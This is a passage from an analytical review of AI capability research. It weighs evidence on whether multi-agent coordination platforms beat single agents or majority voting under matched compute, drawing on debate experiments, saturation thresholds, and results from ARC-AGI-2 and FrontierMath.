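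In a well-known 2010 study, the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tried to measure general capability in groups of people. The researchers put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups varied tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the differences between groups. This factor was only weakly correlated with members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more evenly.

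Other researchers have challenged this. In 2017, Bates and Gupta tested 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group performance. They found no support for the effect of turn-taking. That same year, Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether a general factor existed. In 2021, Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people. They found a robust factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skills did. The factor now has more support than in 2017, but its independence from individual ability is still the weak point.

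The nearest equivalent for AI agents is probably *Superminds Test* (2026), which follows Woolley's approach. It proposes testing societies of agents with structured tasks that isolate different levels of group ability, because watching agents interact doesn't reveal how capable the group is. This is a testing method, and it is still some distance from establishing a general factor for agents. The objection that individual IQ explains group performance would also apply more strongly to agents. If groups built on a strong model did well at everything, the most likely explanation would be the model. Researchers would need to hold the model fixed and vary the platform, then see whether the same platforms did better on unrelated tasks.

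### Putting a price on an improvement

A measure of generality doesn't show how large a gain is compared with other ways of improving AI. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. To calculate it:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance.
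2. Add the technique to the same model and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would reach the second result without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Their example for agents is LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible solutions, tests them and reflects on failures. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Common estimates put the training compute at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. On that benchmark, LATS therefore improved performance more than a roughly tenfold increase in training compute did.

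LATS explored up to eight levels with five candidates at each and called the model twice per candidate, so it used up to 80 times the computation of a single answer. Davidson and colleagues list this computation separately and don't include it in the gain of 10. Because they compared LATS with single answers, their figure supports the counterpart of claim 1, but it doesn't show what GPT-3.5 would have scored with 80 independent attempts and a good way to choose among them.

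The gain also varies by task. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on factual knowledge and mathematics. It showed no significant gain in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. The measure doesn't work for many agent scaffolds, because no amount of training compute lets a bare model browse the web or run code.

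Nothing has fully replaced it. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up for the organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how such gains grow over time, but concluded that the data were insufficient and that its idea of an "average task" was badly defined. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* moved from published results to experiments, measuring how much compute various changes to a small version of GPT-2 saved in reaching the same prediction error.

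Forecasters now more often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. It also reports that the gain can depend heavily on scale, which the 2023 paper had noted only as a possibility. In one set of experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer over an older type of network was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A gain measured at one scale is therefore hard to apply to larger models. These estimates mostly concern training and don't fully capture improvements made afterwards.

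For scaffolds, it is more practical to compare two of them on the same tasks, as Davidson and colleagues also suggested. ARC Prize now does this by publishing a model's results with both harnesses and the dollar cost of each. Converting Astra's 99.9% into training compute would be nearly impossible, because a score so close to the maximum leaves almost no room to see what more training would have added.

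## Whether coordination adds anything beyond extra computation

The best-known figure in favour of coordination platforms comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on its Research feature. On an internal set of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The report does not include the two scores behind that percentage.

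Sceptics can cite the same Anthropic report. A single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

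Neither set of figures shows whether coordination adds anything beyond extra computation. A team with more subagents also uses more tokens, so a correlation between tokens and scores can't separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the team. A single agent might also be unable to make good use of four times the tokens, because its context window would fill up. It would help to compare the team with several copies of Opus 4 that search separately on the same total budget, but the report doesn't include that comparison.

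### The sceptical argument

The general case against reading such results as evidence for coordination goes like this:

1. A team of *K* agents working for *T* rounds makes about *K* × *T* model calls, where a single run makes one.
2. Extra calls raise accuracy even if the instances never communicate.
3. So a team would usually beat a single run even if communication contributed nothing.
4. So a win over a single run is no evidence that coordination helps.

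Premise 2 is true under fairly common conditions. The simplest way to use extra calls is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times independently and a script takes the most common answer. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a vote of five independent runs raises that to 68%, but a 40% chance falls to 32%, because voting favors whichever answer the model gives more often. Voting also needs answers that a script can count, so it works for exam questions but not for a research report.

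The conclusion is about the evidence and leaves open whether coordination helps. Sceptics would also have to run the fair comparison before claiming that coordination adds nothing.

### Splitting a team's gain in two

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's gain over a single run into a part due to coordination and a part due to computation:

*p*(team) − *p*(single) = [*p*(team) − *f*(*B*)] + [*f*(*B*) − *p*(single)]

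Here *p* is accuracy, *B* is the team's budget, and *f*(*B*) is the best accuracy achievable on that budget with instances that never read each other's output, whether through many short runs and a vote, one very long run, or a mixture. The first bracket is the coordination effect, meaning the group's accuracy minus *f*(*B*). The second bracket is the part due to compute.

The equation is always true, since it only adds *f*(*B*) and subtracts it again. But nobody knows *f*(*B*), because nobody can try every way of using a budget without communication. A tester has to pick one method, such as a vote of five, and that method's score can't be higher than *f*(*B*) if it stays within the budget. Subtracting that score from the team's therefore gives a number at least as large as the true coordination effect.

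A team's losses are more informative than its wins. If the team fails to beat a non-communicating method that used no more resources, the coordination effect in that test can't be positive. If the team wins, the tester still has to check that the other method had at least as many resources, and even then the result shows only that the team beat that one method.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies the split to a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, who had five agents debate a question by reading and responding to each other's answers. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the accuracies were:

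| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.670 |
| Debate among five agents | 0.715 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 0.747 |

Debate scored 0.045 higher than a single run, but the vote scored 0.076 higher, so coordination contributed −0.031 (the figures come from unrounded scores). The five votes were the agents' first-round answers, given before they had read each other's. The discussion therefore worsened a result the researchers already had.

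### How many samples a debate costs

A vote of five is still a lenient comparison, because a debate among five agents costs far more than five samples. Suppose one independent sample takes *c* tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of answer. A debate with *K* agents and *T* rounds makes *KT* calls of that size. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the *K* − 1 messages that the others have just written, which adds (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that the same tokens would buy:

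*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* = ℓ/(*c* + ℓ)

The ratio *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that belongs to the answer. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 35 samples. Comparing it with a vote over five samples gives the vote a seventh of the debate's tokens.

Reading makes up more than half of that computation and grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents under the same conditions would use as much computation as 120 samples. If the five agents reread the messages from every earlier round instead of only the last one, their debate would use as much as 52.5 samples instead of 35.

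Two methods can use the same number of tokens but differ in cost and running time. Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so the formula somewhat overstates a debate's cost in dollars. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore tracks six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Since no test can equalise all six at once, the tester should name the ones to match before seeing any results.

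### Why discussion can lower the score

It seems odd that agents would do worse after reading each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how it can happen. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round. A group that starts at 80% falls to 78%, because it has many more right answers to lose. Both groups drift towards the same level,

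*p*\* = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75%.

The model leaves out the fact that real agents are probably more likely to switch answers when more of the others disagree with them. But it shows that discussion can hurt a group that is mostly right, even when each wrong agent is three times as likely to switch as each right one.

Discussion also makes the agents' answers more alike, which weakens a vote. If the correctness of any two agents' answers has correlation ρ, then averaging *K* agents' answers is about as good as averaging *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent agents. If agents copy each other at random until they all agree, the vote is no more accurate than a single run. In the Choi result, the debate's score fell from the vote's level towards that of the single run, which is consistent with copying but doesn't prove that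 copying was the cause.

### The argument from information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from information theory that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same budget for thinking. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that team members pass on. The team produces its messages from the same material, so *M* = *g*(*C*). A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

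*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

A summary of a case file can't contain any clue that wasn't in the file, and it may leave out the one that solves the case. Someone with the whole file could write the same summary and answer from that, so they never have to do worse than someone who has only the summary.

The theorem is sound, but applying it to language models requires assuming that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela state this assumption and work out what follows if it fails. Real models overlook facts in long inputs and get distracted by irrelevant ones. If a model effectively uses only a damaged version of *C*, the inequality no longer shows that this version is better than *M*, so a team whose members filter and organise the material might do better than a single agent.

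The second gap is between having information and working something out from it. In the five-cups example, the instructions fully determine the final order, so writing down each intermediate order adds no information in this sense, but a transformer still needs those written steps when the list is long. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how real models will perform. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same prompt, accepts this limit. A model can gain from extra computation on the same prompt, and discussion is one way to use that computation. Experiments are needed to test whether it works better than voting.

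### Equal thinking budgets in practice

Tran and Kiela ran the experiment with multi-hop questions, which require finding several facts in sequence, such as a building's architect, then the architect's birthplace, then the river that runs through that place. They used questions from FRAMES and the four-step ones from MuSiQue, and tested four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single agent could use the whole thinking budget in one call, while a team had to divide the same budget among its members. Another model graded all the answers against the correct ones.

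The experiment used five team designs. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and workers solve them in order, each passing its result to the next. In the subtask design, workers solve separate parts in parallel. The roles design gives the full question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble design, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two datasets.

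| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
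| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

Teams score higher than the single agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither side has room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the highest average, though its lead over the best team shrinks from 0.030 at 1,000 tokens to 0.003 at 10,000, practically a tie. The sequential team stays about four points behind the single agent even at the largest budget. Its design is the closest to a single agent because it uses the same serial reasoning, broken up by messages, so its deficit is the study's best estimate of how much passing messages hurts performance.

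One exception to the averages is MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, where debate beat the standard single agent by three to five points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela consider the single agent statistically tied with the best system in that setting, and prompting it to consider several interpretations before answering narrowed the gap. Still, this result is the study's most promising sign of a coordination effect.

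The budgets were also imperfectly matched, mostly to the teams' advantage. The budget was only an upper limit, and Gemini often stopped well short of it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed roughly 220 to 290 tokens of thinking as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team, yet the single agent did better. Only the single agent was right on 124 of the 1,175 questions, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never reached, but more often led it away from the question.

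To test the assumption about context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. The sequential team overtook the single agent when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones. The single agent stayed slightly ahead when they deleted the same share, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. These results support the prediction that teams can win when a model uses its context badly, but few real documents have 70% of their words replaced at random. Irrelevant sentences, which didn't put the team ahead, are much more common.

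### Rereading nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used the results tables of nine published studies, including those by Tran and Kiela, Choi and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, to compare teams of agents with stronger baselines than a single run. Eight of the studies provided 474 comparisons between a team and either several independent samples or a single-agent system under a matched limit. The team's accuracy was 0.042 lower on average, and it was no higher than the baseline's in 74% of the comparisons.

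In 268 of the 474 comparisons, the gap between the team and the baseline was small enough that chance could explain it. The team was clearly behind in 171 and clearly ahead in 35. The 74% also includes comparisons in which the baseline may have used more resources than the team. Under the stricter rule, which requires a baseline that used no more resources than the team, the data rule out a coordination gain in 36% of comparisons.

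The gap also varied with the kind of baseline. On average, teams were 0.051 behind independent samples, but only 0.012 behind when the researchers had matched a resource or set a shared limit. The smaller figure is more relevant to the sceptical argument, but it rests on two studies, and 96 of its 114 comparisons come from Tran and Kiela.

Five of the studies compared the same team with both a single run and a set of samples. The team beat the single run in 123 cases, but in 53 of those it tied with or lost to the set of samples. Sceptics predict this effect, though the original win was large enough to stand out from chance in only 15 of the 53 cases.

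The audit is much weaker evidence about multi-agent systems in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies without a systematic search, and six of the nine were designed to check claims made for multi-agent systems. The teams trailed even a single run by 0.032 on average, which suggests that many of them were poor. One pairing of a framework with a small model scored so badly that the software may have failed. A single paper supplies 180 of the 516 team configurations, and leaving it out shrinks the average deficit from 0.042 to 0.029. Results also vary so much between studies that, under the audit's statistical model, a new study could find a gain.

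The results also seem to depend on who runs the test. A system called MAS-Orchestra scored 0.089 above a sampled baseline in the paper that introduced it. In a later study with other models and benchmarks, it scored 0.024 below a sampled baseline, even though the two papers share authors.

Most of the comparisons involve exam questions, mathematics and factual questions that a model can answer in a few minutes. Of the 474 comparisons, 62 involve software engineering or web browsing, and 18 of those used only 20 tasks each. None resembles the 45-agent search for software vulnerabilities that Anthropic ran in 2026. None of the studies controlled elapsed time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, but comparing accuracy at equal token counts doesn't measure time saved.

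### A debate with the wrong messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment, using Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Five copies debated for three rounds. They averaged 19,571 tokens per question, the price of about 22 independent samples. (The answers were short compared with the prompts, so the cost came out below the 35 samples of the worked example.)

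The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 independent samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The estimated difference, debate minus voting, was −1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so the experiment showed no benefit from debate but couldn't exclude a small one. Mixture-of-agents, in which further model calls combine several drafts, did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting with the same number of tokens.

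A placebo version of the debate tested whether the content of the messages mattered. Each agent received messages of the right length from debates about other questions. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with relevant messages. But the real discussion made the agents unanimously wrong more often, on 16.4% of questions compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. For someone who treats agreement among agents as a sign of reliability, this increase is arguably worse than the small loss of accuracy.

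An 8-billion-parameter model is far less capable than today's leading models, and it may be especially bad at recognising a good argument from a peer. The experiment is therefore more useful as a guide to running such a test than as evidence of how leading models would perform.

### When each agent has different facts

In the MMLU-Pro debate, all the agents saw the same question, ran on the same model and got no feedback from outside the group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication could still help, and each changes one of those features.

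Communication can add information if each agent holds evidence that the others lack. Suppose three people each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. Alone, each person can do no better than guess, and a vote among random guesses doesn't help, but three short messages sharing the results are enough to answer the question.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this condition with a hidden-profile task, a group decision in which the facts that point to the right answer are split among the members. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right candidate. The results over 200 decisions were:

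| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from other decisions | 24.8% |
| Debate among agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Vote over five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 calls with partial evidence | 1.0% |

Debate beat voting, including the 30-call vote, which used almost the same number of tokens. By the definition above, this looks like a positive coordination effect, but it is hard to call it successful teamwork when the debating group did worse than chance and worse than a group reading irrelevant messages. Voting did badly because most agents favoured the decoy (about 79% of first-round answers named it), and adding votes made the group more likely to choose it. The irrelevant messages probably helped by breaking up the agreement. An agent whose four peers all named the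 decoy abandoned it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with irrelevant messages.

The agents failed largely because they didn't share what they knew. All five agents disclosed all their private criteria in only 6% of the decisions. In a smaller test with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the group got none of the 50 decisions right, while a single agent with all the evidence got all 50 right. The model wrote 94% of its text as private thinking that its teammates never saw. Communication can help when evidence is divided among agents, but only if they share the evidence and use it.

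Web research creates this condition almost automatically, because each subagent reads different pages. In Anthropic's system the lead agent also tells each subagent what to report, which partly solves the disclosure problem. Some of the 90.2% gain therefore plausibly came from coordination. But the evidence is divided only because the system divided it, and a single agent could read the same pages in turn if it had enough tokens and room in its context. That can work much better when everything fits, as the 92.5% in the table shows.

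### When something outside the group checks the work

An external check, such as a program's tests, can stop agents from talking each other out of right answers. In the earlier example, 30% of wrong agents correct themselves in each round and 10% of right agents go wrong, so a group at 80% accuracy gets worse. If a checker lets through 90% of the changes that fix an answer, the group improves even if the checker blocks only a third of the changes that spoil one.

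In the audit, a team designed by human experts scored 96.5% on a benchmark called SMFR, compared with 57.0% for a vote over five samples and at most 63.0% for automatically designed teams. But the expert team had specialised tools and checks that the voting baseline didn't have, so the result doesn't show whether the higher score came from coordination or from the tools. A fair test would give the same tools to independent copies of an agent. Such copies are a strong baseline on tasks where answers can be checked reliably, because only one of them has to succeed.

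Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test combined a checker with divided evidence on 80 Python tasks. Debate with relevant messages scored 8.7 points higher than debate with irrelevant ones, but the uncertainty interval ran from −1.3 to +18.8. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and exploratory, and it can't separate the effect of the checker from that of the divided evidence.

### When the models make different mistakes

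Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. A team of different models should make less correlated errors, so each extra answer is more useful.

The evidence for this condition is mixed. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 study is part of the audit, ran four debate frameworks, sending each call at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one framework scored 76.7% with both models and 74.3% with the better model alone. Another scored 74.0% with both and 75.7% with the better model alone. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B made the errors less correlated but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points.

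Even a large gain from mixing models wouldn't necessarily be evidence for coordination, because different models can answer without communicating while a script counts their votes. Coordination would explain the gain only if a mixed team that communicates did better than a vote among the same models using the same amount of computation. None of the comparisons pooled in the audit tests that.

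## Whether stronger models make coordination platforms unnecessary

Many of the models in those debate experiments are already out of date, and a platform that helped one of them may add nothing to its successor. This suggests an argument that coordination platforms are only a stopgap:

1. Coordination helps mainly on tasks that a single agent does badly.
2. Models keep getting stronger, so sooner or later a single agent does well at any given task.
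3. So whatever a platform adds on a given task is temporary.
4. So stronger models will make coordination platforms unnecessary.

Controlled experiments can test premise 1, and the history of two hard benchmarks is relevant to step 3. The last step also assumes that people will keep setting AI the same tasks and that the stronger models won't run teams of their own.

### Where a team beats one agent

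The best evidence on premise 1 comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of their December 2025 preprint on agent systems. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of agent tasks, each time as a single agent and in the four team arrangements. (Anthropic had retired one of the models before the last two sets, which is why there are 260 configurations and not 270.)

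The table gives the single agents' average success rate on each set and the relative change with the best and worst team arrangements. For example, +80.8% means that success rose from 34.9% of tasks to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
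| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Averaged over everything, teams changed the score by −0.3%, which is to say not at all.

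The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To judge a merger, one agent can read the news, another the company's regulatory filings, and a third can work out the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results until the end. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another and tends to run out of steps before it has looked at enough. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which every agent could already see) to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third had anything useful to do, and the messages used up the budget.

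Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model, the task and the team. Let *P* be the single agent's success rate on the task, in standard deviations above or below the average. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

This falls as *P* rises and reaches zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Extra agents tend to help below this saturation threshold and tend not to help above it. For example, if a single agent solves 80 out of 100 tasks, a team can solve at most 20 more but could fail any of the 80, and its messages add overhead on all 100.

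The preprint also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in the independent arrangement, where nobody checks the workers, and 4.4-fold in the centralized one, where the orchestrator can catch a mistake before it merges the results. These figures are estimates, taken from the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They can't be rates of wrong answers, because single agents failed 53% of the tasks and no team could have failed 17 times as many. Independent teams did only somewhat worse than single agents, failing 63%. Checking does seem to help, since centralized teams lost track of an established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent ones.

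### How much weight the threshold can bear

The equation has a modest cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit. (With a measure of model strength based on the agent tasks themselves, this rises to 0.413.) A much simpler equation, using only the model's general strength, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. Kim and colleagues' measurements of the coordination itself therefore add very little to the prediction.

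The evidence for the term behind the threshold is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 260 configurations share six benchmarks, so they are far from being 260 independent observations. If the analysis ignores this grouping, a link between baseline and team benefit at least this strong would turn up by chance about 4 times in 1,000. If it accounts for the grouping, the figure is about 1 in 10, too high for most researchers to consider the link established. The single agent's success rate still predicts success in general after this correction, and Kim and colleagues cite this as confirming saturation. But its coefficient is positive, which mostly shows the expected result that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

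The exact threshold is also uncertain. It could be some way above or below 45%, because the 0.040 in the formula has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155.

A more basic problem is that single agents scored almost the same on financial analysis, web research and command-line tasks, between 32% and 35%, yet the best teams gained 80.8%, 9.2% and 1.7% respectively (see the table above). A low single-agent score may leave room for a gain, but whether a team achieves one seems to depend on the structure of the task. PlanCraft has both a high single-agent score and steps that depend on one another, and with only six benchmarks it is hard to tell which of these made the teams do worse.

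In validation, the threshold correctly predicted whether the team would help or hurt in 94% of 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. But each score rests on 20 tasks, so a measured 50% could easily be a true 30% or 70%, and both benchmarks were also used in the equation that produced the threshold.

The preprint's detailed results cover 18 pairings, which is enough for a rough check. If the team's score is the best of its four arrangements, the threshold correctly predicts whether the team beats the single agent in 17 pairings. The exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 65% to 70%. But picking the best of four noisy scores makes gains look more common than they are. If the team's score is the average of the four, teams lost in all nine pairings where the single agent scored 45% or more, but won in only six of the nine where it scored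 less. The rule is therefore more reliable for deciding when not to add agents than when to add them.

The rule is also based on small budgets. The trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, far fewer than a product uses when it works for hours. The budgets were also probably matched less closely than the paper reports. Centralized teams succeeded nearly as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and their losses are stronger evidence against them.

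Finally, a stronger model is not always above the threshold. Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research, all with a higher general score than any model in the original set:

| Model | Alone | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The pattern fits premise 1, because the model closest to the threshold gained least. But teams still helped models that were among the best available in December 2025. The equation was less reliable for choosing the right team, since it picked the hybrid arrangement for all three models and hybrid was not the best for any of them.

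In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right. Premise 1 is a fair rule of thumb for tasks that split into parts, but on other tasks a team may not help, no matter how badly a single agent does.

### Nine days at the top of ARC-AGI-2

In ARC-AGI-2, a predecessor of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced that the best verified score belonged to a system that one independent researcher had built around AI companies' models.

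*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model gets the grids as text, in others it gets them as a slightly distorted picture, and in a third group it writes a program to transform them. Each attempt is made without access to the others. If the early attempts agree, the system stops to save money. Otherwise three judges, all copies of GPT-5.2, each read the full reasoning of every attempt and name a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

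By the definition used so far this is a multi-agent system, since the judges read what the solvers produced. These were the scores on ARC Prize's held-back puzzles at the time of the announcement:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's harness around Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
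| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land's system beat GPT-5.2 alone by 20 points at about 20 times the cost. (Failed calls to OpenAI's servers inflated the bill. On the public puzzles, his own run cost $19.69 each.)

Most of the system's lead probably came from making many different attempts rather than from coordinating them. On the public set, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids, while a majority vote over the same attempts would have solved 120. Judging added seven, and one more came from a judge that combined pieces of several wrong attempts into a right answer. In one of the seven, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, but the judges picked the single correct attempt. This is a real gain for a step that took 13% of the cost. Land also found that iterative refinement lowered the score by making the attempts more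 alike, much as discussion did in the debate experiments.

Land's system held the lead for nine days, or about two months counting from its submission on 15 December. By 12 February, Google's Deep Think had reached 84.6%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists that score beside 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, a single model whose predecessor had scored 37.6%. These results strongly support premise 2 on this benchmark.

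However, Deep Think, the system that overtook Land's, also ran several lines of thought at once, inside Google's product instead of in an outsider's code. Doshi (2025) writes in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that it uses "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". Google has not disclosed whether those lines of thought draw on one another before the end.

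The underlying models had also improved, and Deep Think's scores reflect both that improvement and the gain from parallel reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% alone, and Deep Think scored 45.1% in December. The February version of Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% alone, according to Google's launch announcement later that month. That already exceeds Land's 72.9%, and Deep Think scored 84.6%. The gain from parallel reasoning therefore fell from 14 points to 7.5 as the model got stronger, as expected under the stopgap argument.

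Deep Think's gain grew when measured as the share of the base model's failures it removed, from about a fifth in December to about a third in February. Google changed more than the base model between the two versions, so the comparison is loose, but it still shows how much the result depends on the unit. Near the top of a test, any improvement shrinks in points, whether it comes from a platform or from better training, because few wrong answers remain to correct.

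Land writes that stronger models should score higher in the same design, but that the design's lead over its best single model will probably shrink. He had already moved the design to newer models several times in the autumn of 2025, and he regards the design, rather than the score, as the contribution.

### FrontierMath, where the comparison is harder

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its top level, Tier 4, was added because AI systems solved problems in the lower levels too quickly. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote Tier 4 problems, recalls that AI systems solved about 2% of the early problems. The organisers expected it to take years for any system to pass 5%, but within months systems were solving 10% to 25%. For Tier 4, the organisers asked for problems that a professional mathematician would work on or would hand to an advanced postdoc.

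In May 2026, a coordination platform had the best reported score on Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, a Google workbench that runs on standard Gemini models with no special training. A mathematician agrees on goals with a project coordinator, which then starts parallel workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can use subagents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents share files and send messages, reviewers critique the drafts, and the system records failed approaches so that later workstreams don't repeat them.

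In one example, the user wants an upper limit on the area of a sofa that can turn both a left-hand and a right-hand corner. One workstream collects earlier proofs, and another designs a computer search and shows that it would give a valid limit. A third then takes the search code from the shared files and runs it on many machines.

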